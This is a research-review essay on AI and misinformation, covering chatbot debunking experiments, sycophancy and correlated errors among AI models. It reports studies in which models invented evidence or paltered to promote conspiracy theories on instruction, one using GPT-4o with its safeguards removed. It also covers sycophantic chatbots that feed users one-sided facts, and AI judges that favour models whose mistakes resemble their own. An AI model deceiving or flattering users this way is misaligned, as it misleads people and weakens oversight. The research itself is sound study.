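If chatbots answer better when somebody has already published the facts, they depend on the journalists and volunteers whose visitors they may be taking. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits that produced one. Google may show summaries for questions that are easy to answer in a few lines, which could explain some of the difference.

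Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Reuters Institute's figure was nearly half, but it covered people who use chatbots for news, who may care more about where the news comes from.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also reported a fall in human page views, of about 8% in a year. It attributed the fall to AI answers and to people looking for information on social media. The foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, but did not show that this had happened.

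The evidence on income is thinner. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025 and alleged that its earnings from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from their peak as search traffic declined. Penske is seeking damages, so it has a strong incentive to blame Google, and advertising and shopping habits were already changing, which could explain part of the fall.

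Losses at local newspapers could especially harm AI answers about elections. Gardner found that local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations in the chatbots' answers, more than national outlets did. ChatGPT's answers can be worse when it has to rely on other sources. It cited a website that put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and repeated the mistake. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner told Schaul and Duncan, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." He has since corrected the page.

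Community Notes has a similar weakness. Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduced its own version of notes instead. But research cited by Miller and colleagues found that notes were especially likely to cite fact-checkers when someone had already documented the falsehood. Volunteers can spread professionals' findings very effectively, but they may not have the time or money to do the fact-checking themselves.

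### Can AI carry expert knowledge to the public?

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that chatbots can bring expert knowledge back to a public that now gets much of its information elsewhere. His case rests partly on his claim in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works* that people can reason well and still end up with false beliefs, because they have seen selective evidence or trusted the wrong sources. If so, a source with better evidence should help many of them.

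A chatbot can also find expertise that few people would come across. The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot found the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English. In longer conversations, chatbots can answer a doubter's objections one by one.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* by Richard Williams warns against giving AI the authority to decide what counts as misinformation. Developers need a reliable method to identify misinformation, but they can't know that a method is reliable unless they already know which claims are misinformation. They can test only a small sample of an AI's decisions, so they depend on public argument to find the rest of its mistakes.

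Richard Williams thinks that letting the AI follow expert consensus doesn't fully solve this. Experts sometimes endorse a joint position for practical reasons despite their doubts, and a consensus can change. Some facts, such as that the Sun is a star, are very unlikely to be overturned, but people seldom argue about those in politics. He would prefer many human intermediaries who challenge one another, with AI as just one more participant.

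This objection also applies to human fact-checkers. When users on X asked Grok to check posts, its verdicts agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Developers can also avoid this circularity when a question has an official answer, such as a registration deadline. Competition between human intermediaries doesn't always expose errors. For instance, newspapers' rivalry with radio encouraged the myth of the *War of the Worlds* panic.

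The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Richard Williams worries mostly about AI that deletes or hides what people say, whereas Dan Williams's case is strongest for a chatbot that people choose to consult and can ignore. Someone could welcome the chatbot and oppose giving it power over anyone's posts. Community Notes already works roughly this way, since AI can propose a correction but people with opposing views decide whether to show it.

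They differ more over whether the public would accept AI as a common source of expert knowledge. People on X responded to Grok's fact-checks along party lines when they knew the checks came from Grok. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. If people pick a chatbot the way they pick a newspaper, intermediaries will compete, but experts may reach only part of the public through each one.

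Dan Williams's hope also depends on human intermediaries for evidence, a dependence that has little to do with trust. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that language models checked facts poorly from memory and that good evidence helped them more than extra reasoning did. Today's models are better, but they still can't look up facts that nobody has established. Fact-checkers could measure how much chatbots rely on them by pairing similar false claims, randomly choosing which of each pair to write about first, and asking the chatbots about both.

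## Changing minds in conversation with AI

A published fact-check gives every reader the same arguments, though people often believe the same false thing for different reasons. One person may think the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of the way a building fell, and another because of a rumour about share trading the week before. An article about the building won't persuade the second person. A well-informed friend could answer both, but few people have a friend with enough knowledge and patience. Chatbots can now address the particular reasons of anyone who asks.

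### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups. One group had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their reasons and instructed to persuade them that the theory was false. The other group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations lasted about eight minutes, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

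In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. That is unusual, since people who read an ordinary fact-check often move back toward their earlier beliefs.

Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Only 27% of the debunking group in the first experiment ended below 50 on the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller among people with little trust in AI or in institutions. Belief fell by only about 6 points among those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

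In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had not screened participants quite as the article described, and a coding mistake had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected dataset, released that September, has 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original article, so some may change slightly. Evidence from outside the team is more reassuring. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

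Members of the original team have since tried harder cases. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some argued about it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home with it, and some just read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell substantially more in the first group than in the other two. People in that group who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. (The Anti-Defamation League, which supported the study, campaigns against antisemitism.)

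Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, got a similar result with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. The strongest believers changed most, though they also had the most room to change. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied people with conspiratorial views within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The conversations reduced belief even though fact-checkers had had little time to establish what happened.

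In all these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to change the person's mind. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, instead had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then measured how credible they found the claims and the answers. The ratings depended mostly on characteristics people already had, and were higher among those who accepted the scientific consensus, younger people and those who knew ChatGPT. Wang measured credibility rather than change of belief, so the study doesn't contradict the others. But it suggests that a chatbot's answers may have the least influence on the people who most need them.

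### Facts or manner?

Several experiments suggest that the content of a chatbot's arguments matters in changing people's minds. People are therefore probably not persuaded just because a chatbot never gets angry or makes them feel stupid, and may seem to have no side.

Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found that the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In another test, Costello told Nautilus, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and were instructed to win it over to their own view. The idea that AI succeeds because people see it as free of human bias did not hold up. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the debunking conversation among 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Summing up this work in the ADL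 report, the researchers attribute the effect mainly to the facts in the AI's answers. Hopkins and colleagues found that tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

Research on debunking in general is consistent with this. PsyPost reports that in Stasielowicz's analysis of data from 28,000 people, challenging a theory's specific dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging scepticism. Offering another explanation of the event also helped, as it did in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse fire study.

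This is good news, because people turn out to be more open to evidence than the usual picture of conspiracy believers suggests. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a fact-check of the 2024 chatbot's claims rated 99.2% of them true and none false. But participants had no time to check the evidence themselves, and made-up facts would have looked much the same to them.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

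*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the AI to argue against the theory in half the conversations and for it in the other half. The AI was free to lie in every experiment except the third. The researchers fact-checked the theories with an AI that could search the web and classed 91% of them as false.

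One participant put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. After a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, the estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false evidence. This was an extreme case, but participants' average belief also moved in whichever direction the researchers had chosen.

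| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

In the first two rows, the two effects are close enough in size that the difference could be chance. On average, arguing for the truth was not more persuasive. Costello and colleagues had considered that it might be, on the reasoning that true claims have more good evidence behind them and people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. In the first experiment, participants even rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more.

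The averages don't show how often people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely, but the scale probably accounts for some of the gap, because participants started at about 55 and could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45.

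The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, which left it 5.8 points lower than before the experiment began. But this correction came within minutes, went to every participant, and addressed the specific claims each person had heard. That would be hard to repeat outside a laboratory, where nobody has a list of what a dishonest chatbot told each of its users.

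Telling the AI to be accurate made promotion much less effective and did not measurably weaken debunking. False claims fell from 22.8% of the promoting AI's checkable claims to 5.9%. In about 15% of conversations, the promoting AI failed to make the case for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did make the case, it had about two-thirds of its usual effect. It did so by paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. For example, it could stress a suspicious-looking fact and leave out the ordinary explanation.

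OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did this without being told to be accurate. When researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment mostly followed the instruction. About 41% of the claims Claude made while promoting theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but in early 2026 most had not. People who know how to remove a model's safeguards, as the researchers did in their first experiment, could also bypass this protection.

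Debunking had its clearest advantage over promotion in what participants wrote for other people. In the fourth experiment, they drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the percentage who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would publish one against it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the percentage who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. People seem to need more confidence to repeat a doubtful claim in public than to believe it privately. If the same is true of real posts, which the experiment could not ethically test, debunking would spread further than promotion even where both change the same number of minds.

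Participants became less willing to share the theory even when the debunking had not lowered their belief in it. Conduct can therefore change before belief here, as it did in the witch trials. This should slow the spread of an error, but it could also hide how many people still believe it.

### Does persuading people make AI less accurate?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger study of political opinions. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same AI. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The conspiracy study found no fading after two months, and the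 difference may be that people hear new arguments about policy every day.

Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

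The models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI designed to be as persuasive as possible would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

The errors do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A company that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need it to lie, but could easily end up with one that does, because the company would reward it for making more factual claims without checking whether they were true.

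Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personalising the arguments added less than half a point on average. This seems to conflict with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's argument that earlier debunking failed because it did not address each believer's own evidence. Both can be true, because a chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone can still respond to whatever they bring up. Giving it information about the person beforehand adds little. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

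### Chatbots that agree

Few people ask a chatbot to argue with them. They are more likely to mention what they already think and ask to hear more about it, and the chatbot may then tell them they are right. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers unintentionally cause some of it by training models on people's ratings of answers, because people like answers that agree with them.

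Models don't often affirm a plainly false claim, even when a user insists on it. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which a user kept repeating a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the claim in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Some accepted it in one answer and rejected it in the next. Most beliefs that divide people are less clear-cut, though, and leave models more room to choose facts that flatter the user.

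*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots changed attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, not through praise, which made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots when they had a choice. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

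The pattern is similar for private quarrels. In two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants read about a conflict or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. When the chatbot took their side, they became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. Most quarrels can't be fact-checked, so the experiments show that people became more certain but not whether they became more mistaken.

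In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle with a right answer. A chatbot showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". If the chatbot then shows them 8, 10, 12, the guess looks better but they have learned almost nothing. If it shows them 2, 8, 14, they can see the guess is wrong.

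Among people who saw sequences from a fixed random list, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% did with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose. A chatbot told to confirm every guess led to a similar success rate (8.4%) and a similar rise in confidence. People did no worse with a chatbot told to praise them lavishly (11.8%) than with the ordinary one, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the compliments. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have raised its success rate. But even if everyone who dropped out had failed, that rate would still have been several times higher than the ordinary chatbot's.

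Wishful thinking can't explain these results, since nobody has strong feelings about number sequences. Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically what to expect when a chatbot draws its examples from each user's own guess. Suppose 70 out of 100 people start out leaning towards one rule and 30 towards another. After a long series of conversations, the split will still be about 70 to 30, but everyone will be nearly certain, so the group will be much harder to correct despite having learned nothing.

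### How true facts can mislead a careful reasoner

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that has documented almost 300 such cases, and uses a model to test whether a person who reasons perfectly could also become delusional. Torres's delusion was particular to him, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone could also convince millions of people who have heard the same rumour that it is true.

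In a small example using their numbers, a woman thinks a vaccine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It is in fact safe. Two new reports come out every day. If the vaccine is safe, each report has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being worrying. If it is dangerous, these chances are reversed. Each day she tells the chatbot what she thinks, and it passes on one of the two reports, never inventing anything.

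She assumes that the chatbot picks reports at random. A worrying report is then 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe (0.6 / 0.4), so she multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 for each one. One worrying report takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. A reassuring report cancels out a worrying one. She needs twelve more worrying reports than reassuring ones to become 99% sure of danger. If the chatbot really picked at random, the chance of her ever reaching that point would be less than 1%.

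But the chatbot picks whichever report agrees with what she has just told it. If she says she is worried, it can find a worrying report unless both are reassuring, so she gets one with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If she says she trusts the vaccine, she gets a worrying report only when both are worrying, which has a probability of 0.4², or 16%. Let q be her current belief that the vaccine is dangerous, and suppose she voices that worry with probability q. Her chance of getting a worrying report is then:

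0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

This is 40% at the start, when q is 50%, the same as with an honest chatbot. It rises above 50% once q passes 71%. Three worrying reports in a row are enough to take her past that point, and from then on the true facts she receives tend to make her more afraid. By this calculation, she has about a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous.

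Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses reports. If she knew its rule, she would treat a worrying report after a worried message as weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3. A reassuring report after a worried message would count for much more, because it would mean the chatbot had found no worrying report to offer.

Real users don't know the rule, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated people who suspect flattery and try to estimate how common it is. These people went wrong much less often, but they were still at some risk. A flatterer that used only true facts was more dangerous to them than one that also made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. Among unsuspecting users, the risk rose measurably even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic.

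The model leaves out everything else people read and hear. A real woman with doubts about a vaccine would also hear from her doctor and probably from relatives, and either could break the pattern. The danger should therefore be greatest for people who talk to a chatbot for hours and to hardly anyone else. The example also suggests having the chatbot pass on both reports every day, so that it can't select which one the user sees. Users would find this easier than being constantly suspicious.

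### Who asks to be corrected?

Researchers paid nearly all the participants in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would keep up a demanding political argument with an AI in ordinary life. Their participants could have stopped after two exchanges but averaged seven, so people may find such conversations more interesting than expected. But those participants had already agreed to take part in a survey, and Rathje's participants, given a choice, preferred a chatbot that agreed with them.

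Like published fact-checks, conversations with AI do little for a whole community if they reach few people, even when their effect on each person is strong. The people who volunteer for them may also be the easiest to persuade. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were persuaded more by honest chatbots and also by dishonest ones. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and political views made no reliable difference.

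MIT Sloan suggests building such tools into search engines, so that people who look up a conspiracy theory would find accurate information without asking for a debate. This would reach curious people who would never volunteer for one. It would probably affect each of them less than a conversation does, and people who distrust the search engine may see the answer as part of the conspiracy.

AI could also help people keep a false belief permanently. Suppose each political or religious camp has its own AI, which its members consult about everything. The AI earns their trust by giving excellent advice on matters they can check, such as their health and savings. On the questions that define the camp, it gives the best available defence of what they already think. Believers have always had clever defenders, but those defenders weren't always there when someone had doubts, whereas the AI can answer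 a good objection within seconds at any hour. Another camp's AI might be more accurate, but members have learned to see it as an enemy. The belief would then be locked in, meaning that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

This scenario is conjecture, though researchers have measured parts of it. People prefer chatbots that agree with them, agreement makes them more certain, and several leading models have produced arguments for false theories on request. Nobody has studied long-term users of such an AI. The debunking experiments are evidence against the scenario, because many committed believers changed their minds after eight minutes with an AI that disagreed with them. An AI built to preserve a belief would therefore have to keep its users from starting that conversation, most easily by convincing them that any AI that disagrees with them is biased, which Rathje's participants were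 already inclined to think.

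## When many sources share the same errors

People who suspect that a chatbot is flattering them can ask another one the same question. The second chatbot's answer is informative only if that chatbot could easily have disagreed, because two sources that picked up the same mistake from the same place will both repeat it.

For about thirty years, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. Most relied, directly or through other books, on a count that the American zoologist Theophilus Painter published in 1923. A student who compared ten textbooks would not have discovered the mistake, and their agreement was little more evidence than a single textbook would have been. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, who had a better way of spreading chromosomes out under a microscope, reported that there were 46.

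### How much a crowd of sources is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters judge independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse. Independence matters as much as accuracy, because adding voters who make the same error doesn't correct it.

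Sources are rarely fully independent or exact copies of each other. The correlation between their errors, r, measures where they fall between the two. It is 0 if knowing one source's mistakes doesn't help you predict another's, and 1 if they always make mistakes together.

Suppose n sources each make errors with variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their average then has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent sources would have variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

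m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 sources and a correlation r of only 0.1, the equivalent number of independent sources, m, is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A million sources would also give an m of about 10, because m can't exceed 1/r.

Correlation also determines how many errors a second source can catch. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, someone who checks one of the first chatbot's mistakes with the second has a 90% chance of getting the right answer. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that chance falls to 45%, even though each chatbot is as accurate as before.

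### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards that record how AI models answer multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

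The models answered separately, so they were not copying one another as agents in the herding experiments did. But some of the agreement may come from the test questions rather than from flaws the models share. Certain wrong options would tempt anyone, and where the answer key is mistaken, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, and having the same developer added about 7.

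In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. They had nine models grade other models' answers and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI that checks another's work may therefore miss the errors it would have made itself.

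The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, made by three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, when one model was wrong, a second would also be wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

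Three studies have applied the effective-number formula to panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check descriptions of products sold online.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 small models, each asked in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 out of 10 |
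| 6 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 out of 6 |
| 9 models from 7 developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 out of 9 |
| 21 combinations of model and instructions (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 out of 21 |

Choosing models from different developers helps only in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Among the leading models, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one company (0.40) as between companies (0.42).

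Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If they had judged independently, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. However, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and some sentences were ambiguous, so some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

### Similar answers to open questions

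Models also tend to give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. Different models' answers to the same request were 71% to 82% similar in meaning on average, while answers to unrelated requests were only 10% to 20% similar.

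Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy to beat, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style. They found that even answers expressing different ideas typically scored 70% to 72% if they were answers to the same request. The models still repeated themselves a good deal. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

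People might do the same, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer a few of the requests, but dropped the results because they suspected most of the answers came from AI.

AI can also make people's own work more alike. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, people who could get story ideas from an AI model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but that were more similar to one another than stories written without help. Jakesch and colleagues found that opinionated writing assistants also shifted what people said they believed.

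The evidence on what people conclude is thinner. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what AI models predict, but no more than they would have if people were just learning the truth. The forecasts also didn't become less varied. This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts made just a few months apart, by people who were more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

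Spiro reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. That figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome.

### When one good source beats many

Human sources share errors too, as in the retellings of tulip mania and the matching confessions in Navarre. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At those levels, even an enormous crowd would be worth only three to ten independent people. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as four to six independent ones, though this is rough because Kohli worked from pooled answers and did not follow individual people. On these figures, people are more independent than AI models, but far from fully so.

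Chatbots can also agree because they all give the right answer, in which case more variety would not help. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance was about three times as high between pairs of 2026 models as between pairs of 2024 models, and that the models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor. The 2026 models were also mostly larger commercial ones, so their later release may not explain the increases.

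A more accurate source can also be worth more than a crowd of poor ones. Suppose many sources each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. On a fraction r of the questions, they all repeat one common source, also right 70% of the time, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two of them is then r. A majority vote of a very large crowd gets all the independent questions right, so it is wrong only where the common source is wrong, on 0.3r of the questions.

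| Correlation | Majority of 9 sources is right | Majority of a very large crowd is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 76% |

A single source that is right 90% of the time therefore beats a crowd of any size if the correlation is 0.4. If the correlation is 0.1, the single source beats nine others but loses to a large crowd. In general, one source beats a very large crowd of this kind if its error rate is less than the members' error rate multiplied by the correlation, r.

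A crowd can do worse than this if some questions lead most of its members to the same mistake. Suppose each source is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the questions but only 10% of the time on the rest. Each source is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of a large crowd gets the remaining fifth wrong, so it is right at most 80% of the time. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse on those questions, because adding sources makes a wrong majority more likely.

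*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted. In Kohli's tests, too, the best single model matched or beat the panel.

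However, the researchers needed an answer key to find out which model was best, and someone asking about an unsettled rumour doesn't have one. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

The most accurate source may be a poor way to find errors if everybody uses it. Suppose a whole community relies on a chatbot that gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Nobody will notice its five mistakes by comparing answers. A second source that is right only 70% of the time, but makes its mistakes independently, would disagree with three or four of the five. It would also wrongly dispute about 28 of the correct answers, so somebody would have to check about 32 disagreements to find those few mistakes. That is a lot of work for one person, but it could be worthwhile for a newspaper or a health authority, whose corrections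 reach everyone else.

### Finding sources that err differently

Asking the same model again adds less independent evidence than asking a different model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.68, 32 answers from one model provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent answers. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while a vote among four different models was right 70% of the time. Part of that gap could come from better models on the panel, but when Liu compared panels of equal size and member accuracy, votes among different models were still right more often, by 12 to 17 percentage points.

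Mixing strong and weak models also makes a panel more independent, though not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. On a general test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time and the six leading models 90.0%, but GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%. The mixed panel did best on a safety test, where the leading models were much less accurate.

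A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), replacing a single judge improved accuracy by 10 points when the replacement's errors were least like the judge's, and by 3 points when they were most alike. That comparison covered only six arrangements, and using a model from a different family did not make the errors less similar.

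Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to find models that share fewer errors, without needing an answer key. A file-compression program can shrink two texts more when they share patterns, so it can measure how differently two models write. They used this on 38 models and compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten other tests. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much shared error, beyond chance, as the pairs that wrote most alike. Whether two models' answers meant similar things made almost no difference to how much error they shared. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a panel more accurate.

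Past results, where available, can also help decide how much to trust each member of a panel. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to forecast events and used 160 earlier questions to set each model's weight. On 94 questions settled after the models' training ended, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any individual model or simple average. The models were still less accurate than people trading on a prediction market.

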